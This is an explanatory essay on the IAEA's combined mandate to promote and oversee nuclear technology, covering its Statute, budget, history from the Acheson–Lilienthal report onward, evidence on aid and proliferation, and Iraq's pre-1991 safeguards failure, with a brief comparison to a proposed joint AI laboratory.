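# Promoting and overseeing in one agency, from the IAEA and the WHO to a joint AI laboratory

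## What do the IAEA and the WHO do, and where do their jobs meet?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not use it to make weapons. It also writes safety standards for reactors and for work with radiation. Governments approved its founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. The World Health Organization (WHO), in Geneva, is nine years older and has a far wider job, the health of everyone. The two organisations' work overlaps on radiation, which is a small part of what the WHO does.

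The IAEA has a dual mandate, meaning it was founded both to promote nuclear technology and to oversee it. Promotion is work meant to spread the technology's use, such as advice, training, equipment and advocacy. Oversight is checking the technology or its users and reporting problems. Critics have long argued that promotion biases the IAEA's oversight, and that a 1959 agreement lets it restrain the WHO on radiation and health. Some people now want governments to build advanced AI together in one international laboratory that would also judge whether its own systems were safe, which raises a similar worry.

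### What the Statute assigns

Article II of the IAEA's Statute sets two objectives. The agency is to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and it must ensure, "so far as it is able", that assistance it gives or supervises does not further any military purpose. Safety is not a separate objective. Article II mentions health only as something atomic energy should contribute to, and the protection of health first appears in Article III.

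Article III.A gives the agency seven powers to pursue these objectives. Paragraphs 1 to 4 cover promotion. They let the agency assist research and practical use, act as go-between when one member supplies another, provide materials and equipment, including for electric power, and foster the exchange of information and the training of scientists. The agency now does much of this through its technical cooperation programme, which gives member states nuclear training, equipment and expert help. Paragraph 5 covers safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Paragraph 6 covers safety standards, and paragraph 7 lets the agency acquire its own facilities.

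Some of these powers bind states much more than others. Promotion binds no state, because each government chooses whether to ask for help.

Safeguards bind a state once it has agreed to them. Paragraph 5 applies to material and equipment that the agency supplies or supervises, and beyond that only to what states ask it to watch, so membership alone does not subject a country's reactors to inspection. Most countries took on broader duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT). Parties without nuclear weapons undertake to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and each signs an agreement with the IAEA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington think tank, identifies the model text as INFCIRC/153 in its *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, and also lists an older model, INFCIRC/66, open to any state. These agreements also place legal obligations on the agency,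 which needs money to meet them, as the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, pointed out in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*.

Under Article XII, inspectors may examine designs, demand operating records and enter any place they need to see to account for the material, although the NPT agreements set narrower terms for routine visits. If they find a breach, they tell the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, the agency's smaller governing body. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials back, and the state may lose its privileges as a member. The agency's own penalties therefore consist largely of withdrawing the help it gives to promote nuclear energy, so a state that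 receives little help has little to lose. Heavier measures are up to the Security Council.

The IAEA has weaker powers over nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents and protecting people from radiation. It must apply its safety standards to its own operations and to projects that use its materials or services, and under Article XII it can require such projects to observe them. These powers don't cover a reactor that a state builds for itself, or buys from a foreign company without the agency's help, unless the state asks. For those reactors the standards are advice, and IAEA safety teams come by invitation. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) gives the example of a mission to Thailand under the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, in which visiting experts compare a country's nuclear regulator with the standards. Governments have also accepted some binding duties in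 separate treaties, chiefly the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the parties to that convention review one another's reports, and it gives the IAEA no power to close a plant.

Under Article XII.B, a less familiar clause, the agency's inspectors must examine every operation the agency itself conducts, for both safety and diversion. The agency must immediately correct any problems they find.

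### Who runs the agency

Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every year. The IAEA had 180 members in mid-2025 and now has 182. At the September 2025 session, 153 members took part, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. The Conference approves the budget and admits new members, but the Board makes most of the decisions. According to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page, the Board approves safeguards agreements and the publication of safety standards, makes recommendations on the budget, and appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval.

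The Board has 35 seats. The Conference fills 22 of them by region, electing eleven members each September for two-year terms. Brazil, Nigeria and Sweden were among those elected in 2026 (Yicai, *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国*, 2026). The outgoing Board designates the other 13 under Article VI, which gives seats to the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and to the most advanced member of any region where none of those ten is located. A member's conduct is not a criterion. When the Board made its designations in June 2026, the EEAS (2026) acknowledged their legal basis and, in the same statement, condemned Russia, a designated member, for violating the territory of another member state.

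A Board with this many advanced nuclear states on it understands what it is supervising. But some of those governments run and sell reactors, so there is a commercial interest in nuclear power at the top of the agency, whatever the secretariat does. The arrangement is also hard to change, because an amendment to the Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation) recounts that the Conference adopted an amendment on the elected seats in 1999 and that it has still not entered into force. Removing promotion from the Statute would require the same procedure.

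The secretariat comes under the Board. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has led it as Director General since December 2019. It had about 2,550 staff in 2022, including clerical and support staff. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency’s Secretariat* (2025) counts 1,136 professional staff in regular posts on 1 June 2025, with another 199 posts vacant. The secretariat's staff work in six departments, which correspond roughly to the six programmes in the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

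| Department | Main job | Regular operating budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Energy | Promotion: power reactors and fuel | €47.7 million (11%) |
| Nuclear Sciences and Applications | Promotion: medicine, farming, water | €48.5 million (11%) |
| Technical Cooperation | Promotion: managing training, equipment and expert help | €31.1 million (7%) |
| Safeguards | Oversight: checks against weapons | €171.4 million (39%) |
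| Nuclear Safety and Security | Oversight and advice: accidents, radiation, theft and sabotage | €42.8 million (10%) |
| Management | Policy and administration | €94.6 million (22%) |

In the regular budget, safeguards get €171 million and the three promotional programmes together get €127 million. Technical cooperation projects draw on a separate €129 million from outside the regular budget, which brings promotion to about €256 million. Neither total settles whether inspection or promotion dominates, because some technical cooperation pays for radiation protection and the training of regulators, and the agency is also seeking €159 million from donors for activities not funded by the regular budget. The table does show fairly clearly that the safety programme is small, since safety and security together get a quarter of what safeguards get.

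The departments have their own staff and budget lines but share one Director General and one Board. A separation of functions would go further by giving promotion and oversight to different bodies, each with its own leadership, staff and money.

### Radiation and dose

Ionizing radiation carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, so it can damage DNA and other molecules in living cells. It comes from X-ray machines, radioactive material and space. Physicists measure the absorbed dose, which is the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, in grays (one gray is one joule per kilogram). The same absorbed dose does more harm from some kinds of radiation than from others, and in some organs than in others, so specialists multiply it by a weight for the radiation and a weight for the organ, then add up the results for all the organs. The total is the effective dose, in sieverts. For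 example, alpha particles have a weight of 20 and the lungs a weight of 0.12, so 0.1 gray of alpha radiation to the lungs counts as 0.1 × 20 × 0.12 = 0.24 sieverts.

People receive an average of about 2.4 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources, and a CT scan of the abdomen adds roughly 10. Very high doses kill within weeks. About 4 grays to the whole body, received quickly, kills around half of untreated people. At low doses, the concern is cancer years later. Radiation protection is based on the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, by about 5% per sievert for fatal cancer, with no safe threshold. Below about 100 millisieverts, though, epidemiologists have great difficulty distinguishing cancers caused by radiation from those that would have occurred anyway.

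Suppose an accident gives a million people 10 millisieverts each. The proportional rule predicts about 500 extra cancer deaths, in a population where roughly 200,000 people would die of cancer anyway. No study could detect an increase that small. One honest scientist may report 500 expected deaths and another may report no detectable increase, and the two will sound to the public like opposite findings.

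### The WHO and the scientific bodies

The WHO's Constitution, in force since 1948, sets its objective as "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health" and makes it the directing and coordinating authority on international health work. The WHO has no duty to promote nuclear power. It advises governments about radon in homes, radioactivity in drinking water and protecting patients who have X-rays, and it coordinates a network of hospitals and laboratories that can help in a radiation emergency. Its International Agency for Research on Cancer, in Lyon, studies people whose work exposes them to radiation.

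Two other bodies supply much of the science. The UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955 to review the evidence on radiation doses and their effects, but not to set limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent association of experts founded in 1928, recommends limits, such as 1 millisievert a year for the public from planned activities, not counting natural and medical exposure. The IAEA builds these recommendations into its safety standards, the WHO co-sponsors the main standard on radiation protection, and governments write the limits into law.

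The two agencies' work overlaps. Both want more radiotherapy for cancer patients in poor countries, and the IAEA cites a joint publication with the WHO on how to keep radiotherapy equipment running. The WHO therefore also does some promotion of radiation, for medical use. The agencies share the work on protection standards and emergencies, and after an accident both have grounds to tell the public how much harm to expect. Article III.A.6 of the Statute obliges the IAEA to consult the UN specialised agencies concerned, most obviously the WHO, when it sets standards "for protection of health". But neither agency's founding text settles who has final authority on radiation and health. The critics think the IAEA gained that authority through the 1959 agreement, under which each body consults the other before starting work that touches the other's interests.

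### What a conflict of mandates is

A conflict of mandates is a situation in which doing one assigned job well makes another harder or less rewarding, even when the staff are honest. For example, one official might help a government start a reactor programme while a colleague has to tell the same government that its regulator is inadequate. If the colleague is blunt, the programme may stall, and the Director General answers for both results. A milder conflict involves only money. In his foreword to the 2026–2027 budget, Grossi expects commitments to triple nuclear power capacity to add rapidly to the material and facilities under safeguards, but the budget is frozen in cash terms, so successful promotion gives the inspectors more work without new funds.

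An inspector who takes a bribe, or a consultant who owns shares in a reactor company, has a private interest at stake, and the IAEA has rules for that. Article VII.F of its Statute forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency, and member states undertake not to influence them. The IAEA has also strengthened the provisions on conflicts of interest, including commercial advantage, in its contracts for consultants. These rules do not address a conflict of mandates, where the pressure comes from a duty in the Statute itself.

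Capture by industry is a separate problem, in which companies gain undue influence over the people who oversee them through lobbying, job offers or control of information. This can happen even to an agency whose only task is oversight, so separating promotion from oversight would end a conflict of mandates but might not reduce capture.

It can be very hard for outsiders to tell which of these is at work, because any of them could produce a mild report on a bad reactor. So could a lack of authority, if the reviewers saw only what their hosts chose to show. People may also resist the pressure that conflicting mandates create. To establish bias, a critic has to find judgements that were softer than the evidence warranted, and a reason to think promotion was the cause.

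Promotion might bias three separate oversight jobs, and there is little reason to expect the same effect on each. One is checking for weapons. Inspectors count nuclear material and compare it with a state's records, under an agreement that binds the state, and several powerful governments on the Board badly want to know what they find. The fear is that the agency will hesitate to accuse a country it has been helping, or that its help will spread the skills and materials it must then watch.

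Reactor safety reviewers give an engineering opinion about rare events, usually at the invitation of the government whose plant or regulator they review. A harsh verdict embarrasses that government and may put other countries off nuclear power, while nobody may notice for decades that a verdict was too lenient.

Judging an accident's harm to health means estimating doses and then the cancers they cause, with the same uncertainty as in the million-person example. A high estimate can turn voters against reactors far from the accident. The WHO and UNSCEAR can assess the same evidence as the IAEA. The critics' charge is therefore that the IAEA has used its agreement with the WHO to influence what the WHO studies and publishes.

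## Why was one agency given both jobs?

The first detailed plan for an international atomic agency, written in 1946, deliberately combined development with inspection, on the grounds that an agency that only inspected would fail. That reasoning is still the best case for a dual mandate, but ten years later the IAEA's founders relied more on the argument that countries would tolerate inspectors if technical help came with them.

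### The argument from knowledge

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic atomic science with other countries, provided that acceptable safeguards could be devised first. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) describes this as the first public proposal for safeguards. Nobody had yet worked out what they would involve. The US Secretary of State gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, chaired the group. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and senior executives from General Electric, Monsanto and New Jersey Bell Telephone.

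Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in a little over seven weeks. They first tried to make inspection work, but eventually unanimously rejected it as the main safeguard.

The consultants traced the problem to the technology, because most of the steps towards a power reactor are also steps towards a bomb, including mining uranium, refining it, and enriching it or turning it into plutonium. If countries may do all this for peaceful purposes, the existence of a plant is not a violation, and inspectors must establish what its owner intends to do with the product. They would have to follow the material through every stage in every country. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors, who would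 have to check the staff as well as the instruments.

Those inspectors would also have to understand what they were looking at. The field was changing quickly, and a government that wanted to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating possible. Inspectors could not search effectively for a kind of plant they had never heard of, so the agency had to know at least as much as the operators did. The consultants thought it could stay that well informed only by doing research and building plants itself.

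They also doubted that good people would become inspectors. Inspectors who spent their days auditing and looking for bad faith would have "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and the work might appeal to the sort of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. Engineers building something new would be easier to recruit, and some could inspect as well. Even excellent inspectors could not remove the rivalry, because as long as countries ran these plants themselves, each would suspect its neighbours of cheating and have a reason to cheat first.

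The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still run research reactors, make medical isotopes and generate power in a safer type of reactor, with fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants used "safe" to mean of little use for a bomb, regardless of the risk of accidents or radiation injuries.

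If the Authority had a monopoly on uranium mining, anyone else's mine would be a violation, and an inspector would not have to prove what it was for. The Authority could also choose between plant designs partly by how easy they were to audit, and leave a deposit in the ground if it could not keep track of the ore. Its engineers would visit national reactors to give advice, and the consultants expected them to learn more from these visits than from direct inspection.

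The consultants pointed out that American enrichment plants were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity, but that no law of nature required this. Gas centrifuge plants, which are far smaller and need much less power, later proved them right. Their distinction between safe and dangerous reactors held up less well. It depended on "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing in other isotopes to make it unfit for bombs, and within three months the American negotiator was warning that the public had overestimated what denaturing could do.

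Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the Authority would have a "dual purpose", to promote atomic energy and to maintain security, and they expected a carefully drafted charter to reconcile the two. They also wanted a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American government agencies. Their argument for joining development to inspection was therefore about inspecting others, and they did not propose to let the Authority be the only judge of its own conduct.

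### Why nobody tried it

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he retained the argument from knowledge and listed the promotion of peaceful uses among the Authority's functions. He added fixed punishments for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them.

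The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first, while the United States would reduce its stockpile only in stages, as international control took effect. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes six months of debate in which neither side changed its position. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which examines cables from Stalin's archive, makes it doubtful that better drafting would have helped. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The plan failed over sovereignty and the American monopoly on the bomb, so nobody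 found out whether an authority that developed the technology would also police it well.

### Help in exchange for inspection

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had also tested bombs, and no government was going to give the United Nations control of its nuclear industry. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed a much more modest plan, in which the nuclear powers would each give part of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency. The agency would then allocate the material, according to Pandey (2022). This was meant to benefit farmers, doctors and electricity companies. Eisenhower thought it an advantage that the plan could start before countries had agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

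The United States drafted the Statute with seven other countries, mostly allies and uranium producers, and in 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the group. Inspection was the hardest issue. Under the draft, safeguards came with the agency's help, so countries that needed help would receive inspectors, while countries with their own uranium and plants, including all the nuclear powers, would not. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, objected that this was unfair. He also saw that a capable country could accept inspectors at the project the agency assisted, then use the skills it gained there in a separate programme that nobody inspected.

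The supplier countries would not give material away without checks, and the final conference nearly deadlocked over how much control the agency should have over the plutonium that reactors produced. Under the compromise, countries could keep the plutonium they needed for peaceful work, under safeguards, and the agency could require them to deposit the rest. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) considered the outcome remarkable because all 82 states at the conference supported the text. Seventy signed it on 26 October 1956.

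In 1946 promotion was supposed to make the inspectors competent, but in 1956 it was what the agency offered countries in return for letting inspectors in. Because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly, very little nuclear material passed through the agency, and it was soon offering mainly training, equipment and advice. That has been enough to keep countries interested. Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, calls technical cooperation the main reason that the great majority of members belong.

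The 1968 NPT set out a bargain of safeguards in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. Article III contains the duty to accept safeguards and names the IAEA as the inspector. Article IV affirms every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. The treaty links the two articles by requiring safeguards to comply with Article IV and to avoid hampering economic development. But Article IV does not mention the IAEA. It puts the duty to help on the parties, who may act alone or through international organisations.

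### The exchange in the budget

Safeguards under the NPT cost far more than the agency had ever spent on inspection. Hibbs recounts that the countries with nuclear technology and those without it soon agreed to link growth in safeguards funding to growth in the Technical Cooperation Fund, a pool of voluntary contributions that pays for most of the agency's help. Some participants thought the deal cynical. The table compares his figures with those for 2027, which come from the IAEA and the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that negotiates jointly with China.

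| Year | Safeguards budget | Technical Cooperation Fund | Fund compared with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $1.2 million | about $5 million | four times as large |
| 1994 | about $100 million | about $50 million | a half |
| 2017 | €135 million | €90 million | two-thirds |
| 2027 | €171 million | €98 million (target) | just under three-fifths |

Although their growth was linked, safeguards funding grew about eighty-fold by 1994, from almost nothing, while the fund grew tenfold. The ratio between them has changed much less since then, as one would expect if neither group of countries could get an increase by itself. But figures for four years cannot prove that, and a general reluctance to pay for either job might produce the same pattern.

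Members still argue about this every year. In May 2026, as they discussed another frozen budget, the EEAS said safeguards would probably need more money because the quantity of material under inspection keeps growing. The Group of 77 wanted the regular budget to reflect the "equal importance" of promotion, safety and safeguards. It asked the agency to set targets for the fund "in tandem" with changes in that budget, and to use savings from staff costs for technical cooperation. The group did not oppose more money for safeguards outright. But members usually settle the budget by consensus, so a large bloc that insists on parallel growth can raise the total cost of any increase for the inspectors.

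Safeguards receive 39% of the agency's regular operating budget in 2026 and safety and security only 10%, so equal shares would require a very different budget. Adding technical cooperation projects, investment and the activities for which the agency is still seeking donors brings the total to €759 million. Safeguards account for 29% of that total and safety and security for 18%, partly because the agency seeks donor funding for most of its work against theft and sabotage.

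Technical cooperation is also less about reactors than the word "promotion" suggests. By the IAEA's estimates for 2026, €75 million of the €129 million programme is for medicine, farming, water and similar uses, and €34 million is for safety work such as radiation protection and waste. Nuclear power, the fuel cycle and nuclear science together get €19 million, or 15%. A country that joins for help with cancer treatment may not want a reactor, and the agency could provide most of what it offers in the exchange without advocating nuclear power.

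A shared budget can leave both jobs short of money at the same time. Voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the agency's revenue in 2025, according to the Group of 77. Some governments hold down the regular budget and then pay separately for the programmes they consider vital. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* warns that this practice can distort the balance between members' interests. In June 2026 the Director General told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid their contributions at that point, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

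### Which parts need a single agency?

The argument that inspectors need to understand the technology applies to any inspector, but the IAEA's promotional work gives its inspectors rather little of that understanding. The consultants of 1946 wanted the same people to develop and inspect, whereas the IAEA does not run commercial reactors or enrichment plants and keeps its inspectors in a separate department. It relies on the methods the consultants rejected, as Y-12, the US nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, notes in its account of their report.

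The IAEA did acquire laboratories, and Rentetzi (2022) describes the dispute over the first one in *The Global Experiment*. In 1958 the Soviet delegate argued that the agency could use existing laboratories, and a Czechoslovak colleague feared that it would turn into a research organisation and neglect poorer countries. Henry Seligman, the official who planned the laboratory, thought that the agency needed one for its technical work and to win the support of scientists. The consultants had made much the same case. The General Conference voted for the laboratory, and staff began measuring radioactive samples in the basement of the hotel that served as the agency's headquarters. An inspectorate can have research staff and laboratories like these without any duty to spread the technology.

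An overseeing agency can also hire people who learned the technology elsewhere. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies the START treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors checked each other's strategic weapons. Both countries built such weapons, so they had plenty of people who knew what to look for. An international agency that recruits this way depends on the countries and companies that trained its staff, which raises the risk of capture. Avoiding that dependence is an advantage of the 1946 design.

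Advice may improve oversight too. In 2006, Hibbs attended a four-day IAEA seminar for countries newly interested in nuclear power. The leader of one East African delegation arrived expecting a reactor in ten years and left thinking it would take thirty. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that promotional staff can be discouraging when they know the subject. A separate advisory body could have given the same warning.

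The case for a single body is strongest when that body has a monopoly, which the IAEA has never had. If one authority runs all the dangerous plants, there is hardly anywhere else to learn how they work, and its engineers are the people most likely to recognise a secret plant. Some proposals for a joint AI laboratory repeat this design. But if outsiders who do not build the technology cannot understand it well enough to inspect it, the UN body that the consultants proposed as a safeguard would also struggle to oversee the Authority.

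A treaty can link help to inspection without giving both jobs to one agency. Articles III and IV of the NPT already make that link, and another organisation could deliver the help. The UN Development Programme was an obvious candidate, but Hibbs explains that the IAEA set up its own fund because of a concern that most of the money would otherwise go to more developed and powerful countries. The START treaties involved no technical help, since each side accepted inspectors in return for the right to send its own. That exchange would not satisfy countries that have given up nuclear weapons and cannot inspect the arsenals of those that keep them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Wasil and colleagues also studied, combines inspection with support for peaceful chemistry, but its founders modelled it on the IAEA, so it is weak evidence that the combination is necessary.

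Poorer countries have a better reason to want one agency, because it gives them bargaining power. While inspection and help share a budget, these countries can refuse more inspection until they get more help. If the two jobs were split, richer countries could pay for inspection and neglect the help. But a single agency does not guarantee help, because contributions to the fund that pays for it are voluntary. Two agencies would protect it better if a treaty required countries to contribute to both in a fixed proportion. The agency also has less legal need to offer help in exchange for inspection. Parties to the NPT without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards whether or not they belong to the IAEA, and when North Korea left the agency in 1994, its safeguards agreement stayed in force. Goodwill still matters for the voluntary measures that give inspectors wider access.

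The arguments so far concern weapons inspections. In the 1950s governments expected the IAEA also to inspect for compliance with its safety standards, but no treaty obliged them to allow it, and Hibbs reports that the agency dropped the idea in the 1970s. Offering technical help therefore never gained safety reviewers the same access as weapons inspectors, although reviewers do benefit from knowing how reactors work. Neither access nor expertise is a strong reason for having a promoter of nuclear energy judge harm to health, since UNSCEAR does that work without any duty to promote it.

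## Has promotion weakened the IAEA's checks against weapons?

Critics complain that technical cooperation teaches countries skills they can use to build a bomb, and that the agency goes easy on countries it helps. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because either could be true without the other. A country could learn to handle plutonium through an IAEA fellowship and still face strict inspectors, and inspectors might be reluctant to accuse a country whose only IAEA project was about fruit flies.

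### Does nuclear aid lead to weapons?

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They found that countries that had received technical cooperation on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to reprocessing used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Most IAEA projects don't involve the fuel cycle, so if this aid does cause weapons programmes, the agency could avoid that risk by giving up a small part of its promotional work.

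In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied the aid that governments give each other directly, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of aid that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

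Some cases fit this pattern. Fuhrmann recounts in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the United States supplied Iran, then an ally, with a research reactor, fuel and shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. Between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists secretly experimented with extracting plutonium from pellets irradiated in that reactor. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. But most of this trade runs directly between governments, so it would continue even if the IAEA stopped promoting nuclear technology.

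All such correlations could reflect reverse causation. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors, training and fuel-cycle technology, and to describe the purpose as peaceful. Aid and weapons programmes would then be correlated even if aid had led no government to seek a bomb. Researchers can check that the aid came first, but a government may have decided to build a bomb years before the date outsiders assign to the decision. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after starting their weapons programmes, according to Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Aid may still do harm by helping a government that has already decided on a bomb to build one sooner.

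Miller tested whether nuclear power itself leads to weapons, counting each country once for every year from 1954 to 2000.

| Country's nuclear power in a given year | Number of country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

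These percentages represent about 15 new weapons programmes in all. Only one began in a country with a working power reactor, or four if reactors under construction count, so a handful of cases can reverse the comparison. Miller then adjusted for wealth and industry. On the broader definition, a nuclear energy programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, while industrial capacity multiplied them by more than seven. The effect of nuclear energy was not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% confidence level in any of Miller's nine main models.

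Miller acknowledges that with so few cases, even a real effect might not have reached that level. But most of the estimates were small and negative, which is fairly good evidence against a large effect. Miller also lists 28 countries that had a power reactor operating or under construction at some point up to 2009 but did not pursue a bomb. Among the countries that did pursue one, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without.

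Miller's explanation is that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb easier to build but harder to hide. Reactors attract attention from foreign intelligence agencies and usually come with safeguards. They also make a country vulnerable to sanctions, because most reactors need imported fuel or parts. A government that wants to avoid notice may do better with a small, secret enrichment plant and no power reactors.

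This does not refute Brown and Kaplow, or Fuhrmann. Miller deliberately left out research reactors and training, and more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Help with sensitive technology may well raise the risk, even if a large power programme brings enough scrutiny to offset it. Hymans (2011) doubts that such help raises the risk, and argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's capacity to make weapons. On balance, fuel-cycle aid probably adds some risk, but nobody has reliably estimated how much of that risk comes from the IAEA.

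### What auditors found in the aid programme

No one can identify a dangerous project from statistical averages. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined technical cooperation more closely because the United States pays for about a quarter of it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), the IAEA gave $55.7 million between 1997 and 2007 to four countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Iran received $15.6 million, Syria $14.5 million, Cuba $13.7 million and Sudan $11.9 million. Another $24.6 million went to India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT.

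Many of these projects were about crops, pests or medicine, but three of the Iranian ones concerned the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The State Department concluded that the United States and other "responsible members" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, would have refused to transfer the same technology directly. Iran could therefore get help from the IAEA that some of the agency's largest donors would not have given it themselves.

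American laboratories had been checking proposed projects for weapons risks since an earlier audit. They reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006, but saw only the titles of 1,519 (97%). They flagged 43 as possible risks or as needing more information, and the IAEA approved at least 34 of those. The State Department was partly to blame. It could document its response to only one of the 43, and a reorganisation had cut the staff working on the IAEA and the NPT from 14 to five.

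The State Department defended the programme by saying nobody had shown that any project in the four listed countries had contributed to a weapon. GAO replied that there was too little information to be sure that none had. Both were right, so the audit is good evidence of poor screening but does not show that the programme helped anyone build a bomb. GAO told Congress in 2011 that the vast majority of projects had not involved sensitive nuclear materials or technology.

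In 2004 the IAEA's safeguards department began reviewing aid projects and the equipment bought for them. An aid agency with no inspectors would have found that harder, so this is an advantage of combining promotion and oversight in one agency. But the IAEA kept the results confidential and would not even tell the auditors how many proposals its inspectors had questioned. It also did not systematically check whether people it had trained were still doing peaceful work.

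By 2007 the IAEA was not enforcing its founders' bargain that countries would accept inspection in return for help. About $6.7 million, or 7% of that year's aid, went to 17 countries and territories without comprehensive safeguards agreements in force. Thirteen of these were NPT parties that had missed the treaty's deadline for concluding such an agreement. Many were poor countries with little or no nuclear industry, such as Chad and Benin, so the immediate danger was small. The head of technical cooperation told the auditors that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. That rule makes sense for a development agency, but it means that a country loses no aid by putting off inspection.

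### Iraq before 1991

Iraq is the worst known failure of IAEA safeguards. It joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, counted the declared reactor fuel and found it all present. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were developing ways to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when its programme ended after the Gulf War. The IAEA discovered the scale of the work only in 1991, when its inspectors went in with special powers from the UN Security Council.

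Before the war, the inspectors had done roughly what Iraq's safeguards agreement required. Governments had negotiated the model for such agreements in 1970 and 1971. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, worried about costs and commercial secrets, secured a text that confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. Their wish to protect their nuclear industries therefore weakened the checks on Iraq, but these member states would have had the same reason to limit the powers of an agency that only inspected.

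The agency did have one stronger power, the right to ask for a "special inspection" if routine visits did not give it enough information, but it had never used this to look for a secret site. A habit of cooperating with Iraq may have made officials less suspicious, though they also had few clues about where to look. American intelligence agencies, which had satellites and no duty to promote nuclear power, also missed the programme. In 1983 the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq", and thought that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. Weak legal powers and poor information are enough to explain why the inspectors missed the programme, and there is no direct evidence that promotion contributed.

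### What changed after Iraq

The IAEA's response is a rough test of whether its dual mandate made it lenient, because the agency became much more intrusive while the mandate stayed the same. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites, and asked states to provide designs for new nuclear plants as soon as they decided to build them. Inspectors began using satellite images and intelligence from member states, and wiping surfaces to check for microscopic traces of enriched uranium or plutonium.

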